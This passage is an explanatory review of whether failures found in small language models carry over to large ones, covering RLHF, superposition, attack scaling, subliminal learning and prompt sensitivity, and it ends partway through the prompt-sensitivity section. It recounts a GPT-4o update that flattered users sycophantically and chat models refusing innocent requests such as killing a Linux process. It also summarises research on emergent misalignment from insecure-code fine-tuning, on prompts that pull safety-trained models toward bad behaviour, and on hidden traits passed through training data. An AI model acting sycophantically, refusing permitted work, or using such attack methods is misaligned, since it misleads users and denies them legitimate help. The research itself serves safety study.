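# Do the fragility and drift of small language models carry over to large ones, and what do RLHF and output filters change?

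## What fragility, drift and transfer mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Researchers usually measure its size in parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Much of what they know about how these models fail comes from small models, which have up to about 10 billion parameters, or from toy networks, which are far smaller and learn an artificial task so that researchers can analyse how they work. The systems people use mostly run on large models, which have about 70 billion parameters or more, or are leading commercial models whose makers do not disclose their size.

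A test on a small model can miss a danger in a large one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned existing models, which means training them a little further on a narrow set of data, in this case programming answers with security holes. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code and had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as power, harm and deception. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the two copies scored almost the same. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, the insecure-code copy scored 3.74 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Given an unfinished sentence about a betrayal of trust, DeepSeek's secure-code copy wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code copy wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

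*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code also lowered alignment in four other large models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. But size alone does not determine the effect. Insecure code had no effect on a 120-billion-parameter model in Schreiber and Goldstein's set. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all twelve models they trained became misaligned, so a test on a small model would probably have revealed the danger of that data.

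A model is fragile if a small change to its input, weights or setting causes a large change in its behaviour. The everyday example is a reworded or reformatted prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2024), whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found that formatting changes that didn't affect the meaning could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Weights can also change, for example when an operator rounds them to fewer digits to fit the model on a cheaper chip, or when a memory fault flips a single bit. After either change, a model that could do long division may no longer be able to.

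Drift is a gradual change in a model's behavior over a conversation, over further training, or between versions of a service. A tutoring assistant told to give only hints might be handing out full solutions by the fortieth message. A company that trains a finished model further on its own support tickets might later notice that the model refuses fewer harmful requests. A service can also change while its name stays the same. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it applauded a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. After the update, a customer who had tested the service in March was relying on results for a different model.

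Fragility and drift overlap. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code training took about 40 steps, very little compared with the original training, so one could call its effect fragility. It counts as drift because the change built up over those steps.

### Occurrence, rate and cause

A finding about small models transfers if it also holds in a large model. This can mean that the same failure occurs in the large model, that its rate follows the trend among small models, or that it has the same cause. A finding can transfer in one of these senses but not in another.

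In an invented example, a team finds that a spelling mistake in a question makes small models fail on questions they otherwise answer correctly. The failure rate is 40% at 1 billion parameters and falls by a fifth with each doubling in size, to 32% at 2 billion, 26% at 4 billion and 20% at 8 billion. If the trend continued for four more doublings, the rate would be about 8% at 128 billion parameters. The team tests a model of that size and measures 19%. The failure carries over to the large model, but at more than twice the predicted rate.

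The team then finds that the small and large models make errors for different reasons. In the small models, a misspelt word breaks into fragments that were rare in the training text. The large model can process the word, but its later training rewarded short, offhand replies to careless writing, and short replies contain more errors. Extra training on misspelt words would therefore fix the problem only in the small models.

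Even if the team had measured 8%, the finding would not have transferred in full, because the cause would still have been different. The cause can also transfer without the failure. The large model might break the word into the same fragments but recover the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Someone deciding whether to test for a failure needs to know only that it can occur. Estimating how many users it will affect requires knowing the rate, and a repair is unlikely to work unless the cause is known.

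### From text prediction to a deployed system

The invented large model failed because of something that happened after it had learned to predict text. Real systems have several such layers.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, answers in two sentences and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is all training after text prediction.

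Post-training usually begins with examples of questions and good replies. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now in these examples. According to Lambert, the 2022 recipe used about 10,000 of them and Tülu 3 used about a million.

Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such pairs, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. In the standard version, the scores of answers A and B determine the probability that a person prefers A:

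P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

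Next, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model being trained, π_ref a frozen copy of it from the start of training, and β the weight of the penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a penalty of this kind at every token (a word or piece of a word) to guard against over-optimisation. Over-optimisation occurs when answers keep scoring higher while their real quality falls, because the reward model only approximates what people want.

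KL divergence, the second half of the expression, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outcomes of P · ln(P / Q)

Suppose a model can either refuse or answer a borderline question. Before training it refuses 90% of the time and answers 10%; afterwards it refuses 60% and answers 40%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), which comes to −0.24 + 0.55, or about 0.31. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. The positive term comes from answering, which used to be rare, so the penalty is greatest for answers that the starting model would seldom have given. Swapping the two models gives 0.23, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often talk of it as one.

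The best possible model under this objective gives each response its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the same example, if the reward model scores answering one point above refusing, the share of answers rises from 10% to 23% with β at 1, and to 86% with β at 0.25. Two models trained with RLHF on identical human preferences can therefore behave very differently because of one setting that users never see.

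For real text nobody can add up all possible answers, so developers sample answers from the new model and average the difference in log-probability between the two models. This average is a useful measure of drift. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the divergence on a new task predicted very closely how much a model had forgotten of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). But the divergence doesn't measure the direction of the change. It is about 0.19 whether a model goes from refusing half of all borderline questions to refusing 80% or to refusing 20%.

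These steps were standard around 2022. Leading models now go through many rounds of post-training, and RLHF is one of several methods used. Another is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

The operator then runs the finished weights inside a larger system and places system instructions, which the user often can't see, before the conversation. These instructions may give the date, assign a role or correct an unwanted behaviour, and they can determine whether a failure appears at all. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained first on insecure code and then on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The added training reduced misalignment in standard tests, but the misalignment persisted when the system instructions set up a coding task.

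Many operators run filters, which are separate classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. The software that serves the model also fixes settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. It is hard to tell from outside which layer produced a given behaviour. For example, chat models of 2023 became notorious for refusing innocent requests, such as how to "kill" a Linux process, and people blamed RLHF. Lambert argues that deployment settings such as the system instructions contributed to those refusals along with training.

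A typical small-model experiment has few of these layers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran most of their tests on base models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the part that outputs words with one that outputs a label, such as spam or not spam, and trained the result on 20,000 labelled examples. These classifiers had no RLHF or other safety training, no system instructions and no filter. This allows a clean comparison across sizes, but it cannot show whether post-training would introduce new failures or whether a filter would catch the ones found.

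### What counts as a successful attack

Howe and colleagues measure fragility to hostile inputs by the attack success rate, which is the share of cases a model gets wrong after an attack among those it handled correctly before. Excluding the cases it already got wrong matters a lot when models differ in size. In their only test with free-text answers, which used harmful requests that a model should refuse, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 refused only 55.6% before any attack, while the 14-billion version refused 98.1%.

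Suppose an attack breaks one refusal in five across 1,000 such requests. The small model already answers 444 and now answers another 111, so its total rate of harmful answers is 55.5%. The large model already answers 19 and now answers another 196, which makes 21.5%. The attack worked equally well on both models, but the small model's total is higher because it refused fewer requests before the attack. Comparing the totals would therefore make the small model look far more fragile than the large one.

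Not everyone uses this definition, and other choices also affect the attack success rate. An attack that works 2% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 50 independent tries about 64% of the time, so the rate depends on whether a study counts successful tries or targets broken at least once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing these two kinds of rate to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They also treat the system instructions and temperature as part of what is being tested, so the same weights can have several attack success rates.

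Free text also needs a judge, usually another model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 responses from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge found a higher rate for the older model (4.4% against 1.9%), and another found a higher rate for the newer one (7.7% against 3.5%). A human annotator's labels put them at 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to tell which was weaker. Because the labels came from only one person, they are a reference point more than the truth, but the spread among judges is reason enough to distrust a trend pieced together from different studies. A comparison between a small model and a large one is most reliable when the same team attacked both with the same effort and used the same judge.

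### Why researchers use small models

The most obvious reason to study small models is that large ones take more computing power. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes up to 72 billion parameters, but Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion because they lacked the computing power to go further. Post-training takes even more. Lambert notes that a single experimental run in large-scale reinforcement learning research can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time.

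Researchers also have much more access to open models than to commercial ones. Some attacks need a model's internal gradients, which only open weights provide. Pythia, one of the two model families in Howe and colleagues' study, includes ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They share a consistent architecture and public training data, so they differ in little besides size. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, they received only the finished model and could not see when during training its behaviour had changed.

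Small models also make it more affordable to repeat a run, which is useful because a single run can be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein trained most of their open models twice, changing only the random seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the harm from insecure code was clear in one run (2.06 points) and just short of statistical significance in the other (0.99 points), so a team that could afford only one run could have published either result.

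## What theory and toy networks predict

Researchers who train a toy network know exactly what it has to learn because they designed the task. Theorists instead derive what must follow from a few assumptions, without training anything. Either approach can show how a failure could arise in a language model, but only tests on language models can show whether it does arise that way, and how often.

### Superposition and adversarial inputs

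Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French, and researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps it.

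Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a toy autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of feature values. A matrix W compresses it into a shorter list h, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = W · x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. In one version, the network had five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When most features were present in every input, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

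Rare features can share space because they seldom occur together. If five features are arranged as a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength gives each neighbour a false reading of about 0.31. A negative offset pushes that reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

This defence works against ordinary inputs, but an adversary can add small amounts to many features at once, chosen so that the false readings all point the same way. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, so that any two overlap by about 0.2. If each feature had its own dimension, a nudge of size 0.1 could move a reading by at most 0.1. Leaving aside the offset and the ReLU, the same nudge spread across the overlapping features moves it by √5 × 0.1, or about 0.22, where 5 is the number of features per dimension.

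Elhage and colleagues perturbed the inputs to toy networks by up to one tenth the size of the average input. The networks' vulnerability to these perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

The result depends on features being rare, outnumbering the dimensions, and being directions that add linearly. If these conditions hold in language models, large ones should be open to the same kind of attack. But the toy network gives no reason to expect large models to be more or less fragile than small ones, because fragility depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, and a wider model has more dimensions but presumably also learns more features. The toy adversary also adjusts features directly, while someone attacking a chatbot usually has to choose words. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply the result to real networks,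 since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. They then trained the networks on attacked inputs, which made them more robust and also reduced superposition. The ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust ones.

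In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody had a way to set the amount of superposition by hand. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into rarely active features. It reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately. This suggests that those classifiers have less superposition, unless robust training makes activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

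Other evidence makes this less certain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes work by Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features differently and found that it could rise as a network became more robust, depending on how hard the task was for a network of that capacity. It also describes cleaner evidence from Stevinson and colleagues. When a toy classifier had as many dimensions as classes, the directions settled at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed. In image transformers, attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the narrow layer got narrower. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how common this is in deep networks generally.

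The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of features that have unrelated meanings but overlap in two very small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They then put text that strongly activates one feature in front of a prompt and checked whether words belonging to the other entered the model's top 30 predictions. For place names in Llama 3.1 70B, this happened 28% of the time with text chosen to activate an overlapping feature and 24% with random text, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 2 in Pythia-70M. Some other kinds of feature showed no clear gap.

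So at least some overlaps found in a 70-million-parameter model also occur in one a thousand times larger. But changing next-word predictions by a few points is a much smaller effect than making a model answer a request it would normally refuse, and the experiment doesn't show how much superposition contributes to successful attacks on chatbots. Damage to a single neuron can also matter far less in a larger model. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia family, in which removing one neuron that responds to French text raised the prediction loss by 8% at 70 million parameters and by 0.2% at 6.9 billion.

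The missing experiment is to reduce superposition in a language model and then attack the model. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) provides the first half, a fine-tuning method that keeps features nearly at right angles without hurting performance on the task. It leaves open whether such a model is harder to attack.

### Behaviour Expectation Bounds

Safety training usually makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) worked out what an attacker could do with the remainder. Their framework, Behaviour Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. It treats the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two others:

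P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a distribution over badly behaved text, and P₊ is a distribution over well-behaved text. The weight α is P₋'s share of the mixture before any prompt.

A prompt changes the weights. Text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence for the bad part, and the mixture shifts towards it, much as a reader who has seen three rude sentences expects a fourth. The theorem assumes that each sentence drawn from P₋ supplies on average at least β nats of such evidence. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in RLHF.) A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one nat multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 2.7. The theorem also assumes that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for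 any small ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The share α appears only inside a logarithm, so the prompt length needed grows slowly as α shrinks. Suppose each sentence supplies 0.5 nats. If the bad part starts with a share of 1 in 100, about 9 sentences give the two parts equal weight, since ln(100)/0.5 is 9.2. If training has cut the share to 1 in a million, it takes about 28, since ln(1,000,000)/0.5 is 27.6. Making the share 10,000 times smaller therefore only triples the number of sentences needed for equal weight. The formula's other terms add the same amount in both cases, about 7 sentences if ε is 0.1.

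This is a problem for any training that only lowers the probability of harmful answers. RLHF is an example, because the best model under its objective only rescales the original model's probabilities, so a harmful answer can become extremely rare but never impossible. Users who type ordinary questions would see a real improvement, but someone willing to write a page of text might not notice much difference. The formula gives a prompt length that is guaranteed to be enough, so shorter prompts may also work.

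Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln(100)/β to the length of prompt the attacker needs, or another 9 sentences in the example. Protective system instructions add an amount roughly proportional to their own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them as well.

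Training could even make the attack easier if it makes bad text stand out more from good text, because each bad sentence then becomes stronger evidence. At 2.5 nats per sentence, an attack on a model with a bad share of 1 in a million takes only about 6 sentences, compared with 9 for a share of 1 in 100 at 0.5 nats. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a model after RLHF as in its base model. They offer this as a conjecture about RLHF, and that caution seems right given how indirect their measurement was.

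The assumption that the two parts are separable is demanding. Any distribution can be split in two, but P₋ must also stay bad however long the text gets and stay distinguishable from P₊ throughout. Suppose a model ignores everything written so far and produces a bad sentence one time in 100. Its bad behaviour never disappears, but no prompt can make it more frequent. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because a persistently bad part would need a fixed share of the distribution, and the chance of n bad sentences in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which soon falls below any such share.

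Real language models respond to context, unlike this one. But safety training might make them somewhat more like it by teaching them to behave well after bad text. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it could differ between behaviours in the same model.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model a little above the small range. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy on statements that display a bad behaviour. They fed text from the stand-in to the original chat model and measured how quickly the two converged. From this they estimated that about three sentences would make the chat model behave badly. It did begin to do so at around that length, although some of its answers still tried to avoid the behaviour. A standard protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their tests,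 they estimated the bad share at between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion.

The test shows that a few sentences can pull a safety-trained model towards a badly behaved twin. It doesn't show that the twin was already inside the model, since the fine-tuning may have created it. The experiments also use the chat model in two ways that are, strictly, incompatible. In one experiment it represents the well-behaved part and stays about 20 nats per sentence away from the stand-in. In another it represents the whole mixture and converges with the stand-in.

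The practical warning still holds despite these doubts. If a suitable context can make a behaviour common again after training has made it rare, that would explain why DeepSeek's misalignment persisted in coding tasks in *Conditional misalignment*, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The formula does not include parameter count, so applying it to a larger model would mean measuring α and β again, and there is no obvious reason to expect either to stay the same.

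### Subliminal learning

In Behaviour Expectation Bounds, unwanted behaviour comes from a prompt. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that it can also come from training data with no visible connection to the behaviour, and called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They discard every response that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student, another copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then names owls more often than it did before when asked for its favourite animal.

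They also proved a theorem about a very simple case. Teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on some task, adjusting its weights slightly in the direction that most reduces its error. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To a first approximation, this step can't make the student worse at the teacher's task and will usually make the student better at it.

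The reason takes only a line or two. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in outputs for a small change in weights. The teacher's outputs shift by J·d. To reduce the squared difference, the student moves its weights in the direction Jᵀ·J·d. The overlap between the two movements is

d · (Jᵀ · J · d) = |J · d|²

and a square can't be negative.

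A network with two weights shows how weak this guarantee is. Suppose the teacher's step raises both weights by 0.1, and the unrelated output equals the first weight minus half the second. That output rises by 0.05. The student can match it by raising its first weight by 0.04 and lowering its second by 0.02. This moves the second weight the wrong way, but the student still gets a tenth of the teacher's improvement. If the output had been the first weight minus the second, the teacher's output wouldn't have changed and the student would have learned nothing.

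Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network with handwritten digits. They gave the network some extra outputs that had no meaning and trained the teacher to recognise digits with its ordinary outputs. They then trained the student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any. This worked only when teacher and student had the same starting weights. If the student starts from different weights, the adjustments that reproduce the extra outputs may have nothing to do with digits.

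The result depends on the shared start, so size alone should not prevent the effect. A company that fine-tunes a large model on text from another version of the same model could pass on traits that no inspection of the text would reveal. Text from an unrelated model should be much safer. But the theorem doesn't cover real fine-tuning, which takes many steps and uses sampled words rather than complete outputs.

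Experiments on language models mostly support the prediction about shared starts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloud and colleagues' finding that a student built on a different base model from its teacher doesn't pick up the teacher's trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites an exception found by Draganov and colleagues (2026), in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on a wide range of subjects. Perhaps broad answers carry faint clues that any model can use and that lists of numbers lack. If so, training on another company's model would be less of a safeguard than the toy experiment suggests.

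In experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, most of the signal that carried the trait through the numbers came from a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those places from the student removed most of the effect. One early proposal was that particular words and numbers become entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, but Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer doesn't need this.

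Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between a model's trait and the numbers it generates depends on meaning, as it would if an owl-loving model favoured numbers that its training text associates with owls. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link based on meaning but strengthen one based on accidental connections. Transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that the link depends on accidental connections. Interference between overlapping features could produce such connections, so superposition may contribute here too.

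The models come from different families, the noise levels differed, and Llama's attention weights received no noise, so the two factors don't establish a trend with size.

Researchers still disagree about what the student learns. Blank and colleagues, whose work Amjith and colleagues summarise, found that it acquires a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its activations, that resembles the effect of the teacher's instructions. Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they had used such a vector to bias the teacher. When they gave the teacher written instructions instead, the student's preferences changed at least as much, but it showed no matching vector.

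A student may also pick up a different trait from its teacher's. Amjith and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B students on numbers generated by teachers that loved cats or hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students named cats in 42% of answers after a loving teacher and 39% after a hating one, against 8% for the original model. They had mostly picked up the topic rather than the attitude. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers after a loving teacher and 3% after a hating one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 traits at a time in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 75% of cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A safety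 check that tests only for the teacher's trait would miss many of these changes.

Data may carry a trait even when a student trained on them shows no change. Hu and colleagues searched for the instructions that would make the original model most likely to produce a given dataset. In 18 of 20 attempts on data from Qwen2.5-7B, the instructions they recovered named the right animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had no effect on the student. When they trained students on those datasets differently, for example by adjusting only the weights that represent input tokens, some picked up the trait. So if a large model failed to show subliminal learning, the cause might be the training method rather than the model's size.

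These 2026 experiments on the mechanism used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and Zhong leave leading commercial models to future work. There is good reason to expect the effect in a large model trained on the output of related models, but these experiments give no basis for estimating its strength.

### From a possible cause to its size

The size of each effect depends on quantities that are easy to know in the toy version but hard to measure in a real model. In superposition, the effect depends on the number of features per dimension. In Behaviour Expectation Bounds, it depends on the bad part's share and the evidence in each sentence, and in subliminal learning, on how far the teacher's training shifts outputs unrelated to the trait. Researchers have had to rely on substitutes for these quantities, such as the error of a sparse autoencoder or a copy fine-tuned to misbehave.

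Toy results can therefore identify a possible cause of a failure, but they don't show how large its effect will be in a real model. They help in deciding what to test, such as long prompts as well as short ones, or data from related models. Finding out how often a large model will fail still requires measuring the failures directly, preferably in models of several sizes.

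## Input and weight tests across model sizes

Researchers can see how a failure changes with size by running the same test on models of different sizes. They have put adversarial text into prompts, reworded questions, inserted errors into half-finished solutions and damaged stored weights. Larger models are usually less affected, but the difference depends heavily on the type of disturbance, and the smallest model is not always the most affected.

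### Adversarial inputs

Howe and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes, with their largest Pythia model having about 1,500 times as many parameters as their smallest. Their classifiers covered six tasks. Two of these, Spam and IMDB, required ordinary reading to decide whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. In WordLength, a more mechanical task, the model had to decide whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second. Automated attacks then added a short piece of text to each input to try to make the classifier change a correct answer.

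The effect of model size depended on the task, so testing only one task could have been misleading. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against the one with about 12 billion. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

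Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were also mixed. Larger ones resisted attacks better on IMDB and on a task about harmless replies, but not on Spam. The gaps between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training text also mattered, in which case two small models could differ in fragility because they were trained on different text. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, much of it written by larger models, while Pythia was trained on about 300 billion.

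Only the free-text test on harmful requests gave a clean trend, with each larger Qwen2.5 model harder to attack than the one below it. The Qwen2.5 models were the only ones in the study with safety training before the attacks. Howe and colleagues think this explains the trend, because in their later experiments larger models learned more from each adversarial example. That is plausible, but the test also differed from the others in its task and in needing a judge, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

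Some attacks may work better on large models. Howe and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues (2024), who found that prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour were often more successful against larger models that accept longer prompts. This is presumably because a model that learns well from its prompt also learns from the bad examples in it.

### What attack and defence cost

The attack success rate also depends on how much computing power the attacker uses. Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models took more attempts before an attack succeeded, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each attempt still took more computing power against a larger model, because the attacker had to run that model.

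Defenders can also use more computing power. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the results. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power overall. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but the advantage did not grow.

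Howe and colleagues then worked out how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on training. On logarithmic axes the relationship is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

attack compute needed = c · (defence compute)^s

A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double its compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia on Spam. If it were 0.5, each doubling by the defender would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much compute. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times its original compute and the attacker 32 times.

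The slope favours attackers, but for a given amount of computing power used in defence, larger models took more computing power to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. That is a long extrapolation from spam classifiers, and it assumes that the defender has trained against the right attack. When the adversarial text appeared in a slightly different place from the one used in training, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When it appeared in a very different place, models of all sizes failed to resist reliably.

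### Altered questions

Most people who disturb a model's input aren't attacking it. They misspell words, write casually or put a sentence in the passive. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had GPT-4o make small changes of this kind to existing test questions, and people checked the results. Among other tests, they gave Llama 3.1 models of three sizes school maths problems with 13 types of change, using about 100 problems for each type. Their score is

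U = average of |m − o| × 100

where o is 1 if the model solves the original problem and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the same for the altered version. A score of 10 means that ten problems in 100 went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Change to the problem | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Synonym, idiom or invented word | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
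| Names and customs from another region | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 types | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

All 13 scores were lower at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. The average then rose slightly in the largest model. Each test had 100 problems, so one problem changes a score by one point. Most of the differences between the two larger models could therefore be chance, as could the drop in the negation score from 22 to 17.

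Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. Their results suggest a milder conclusion, because the 70-billion-parameter model also coped very well with synonyms, idioms and invented words, which are hardly superficial changes. Negation is the real exception, but it tests something different. Adding "not" to a problem often changes the correct answer, and when it does, a model that answers as before is wrong. A model resists a spelling mistake by treating the altered problem as the familiar one, which is the wrong response to a negation.

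As with adversarial inputs, a result from one task is a poor guide to another. Training models to reason step by step helped with negation in maths, where GPT-5 scored 7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9, against 15 for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (lower is better). But when the task was to find names in text, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13.0 across all types of change, worse than the 7.4 for BERT, a far smaller and older model fine-tuned for the task.

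The score also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model solves each problem with probability p, independently on each try, and the change in wording has no effect. The two results will still differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 9.5% for one that is right 95% of the time. Some of the improvement from 8 to 70 billion parameters may therefore come from better maths rather than a steadier response to wording.

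### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Two works seem to conflict on whether larger models are less sensitive to how a prompt is written. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity fell with size within each series. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) states that scale leaves sensitivity largely intact.

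Qin and colleagues measure how groups of words affect the model's score for the correct answer. An interaction is the part of the score that appears only when every word in a group is visible. Their example is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0, or 1.2.

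They then make a trivial change to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and compare each strong interaction before (I₁) and after (I₂):

change = |I₁ − I₂| / ½(|I₁| + |I₂|)

The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, a result of about 0.03. The interaction in a larger group that also included "NOT" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, a result of 2.

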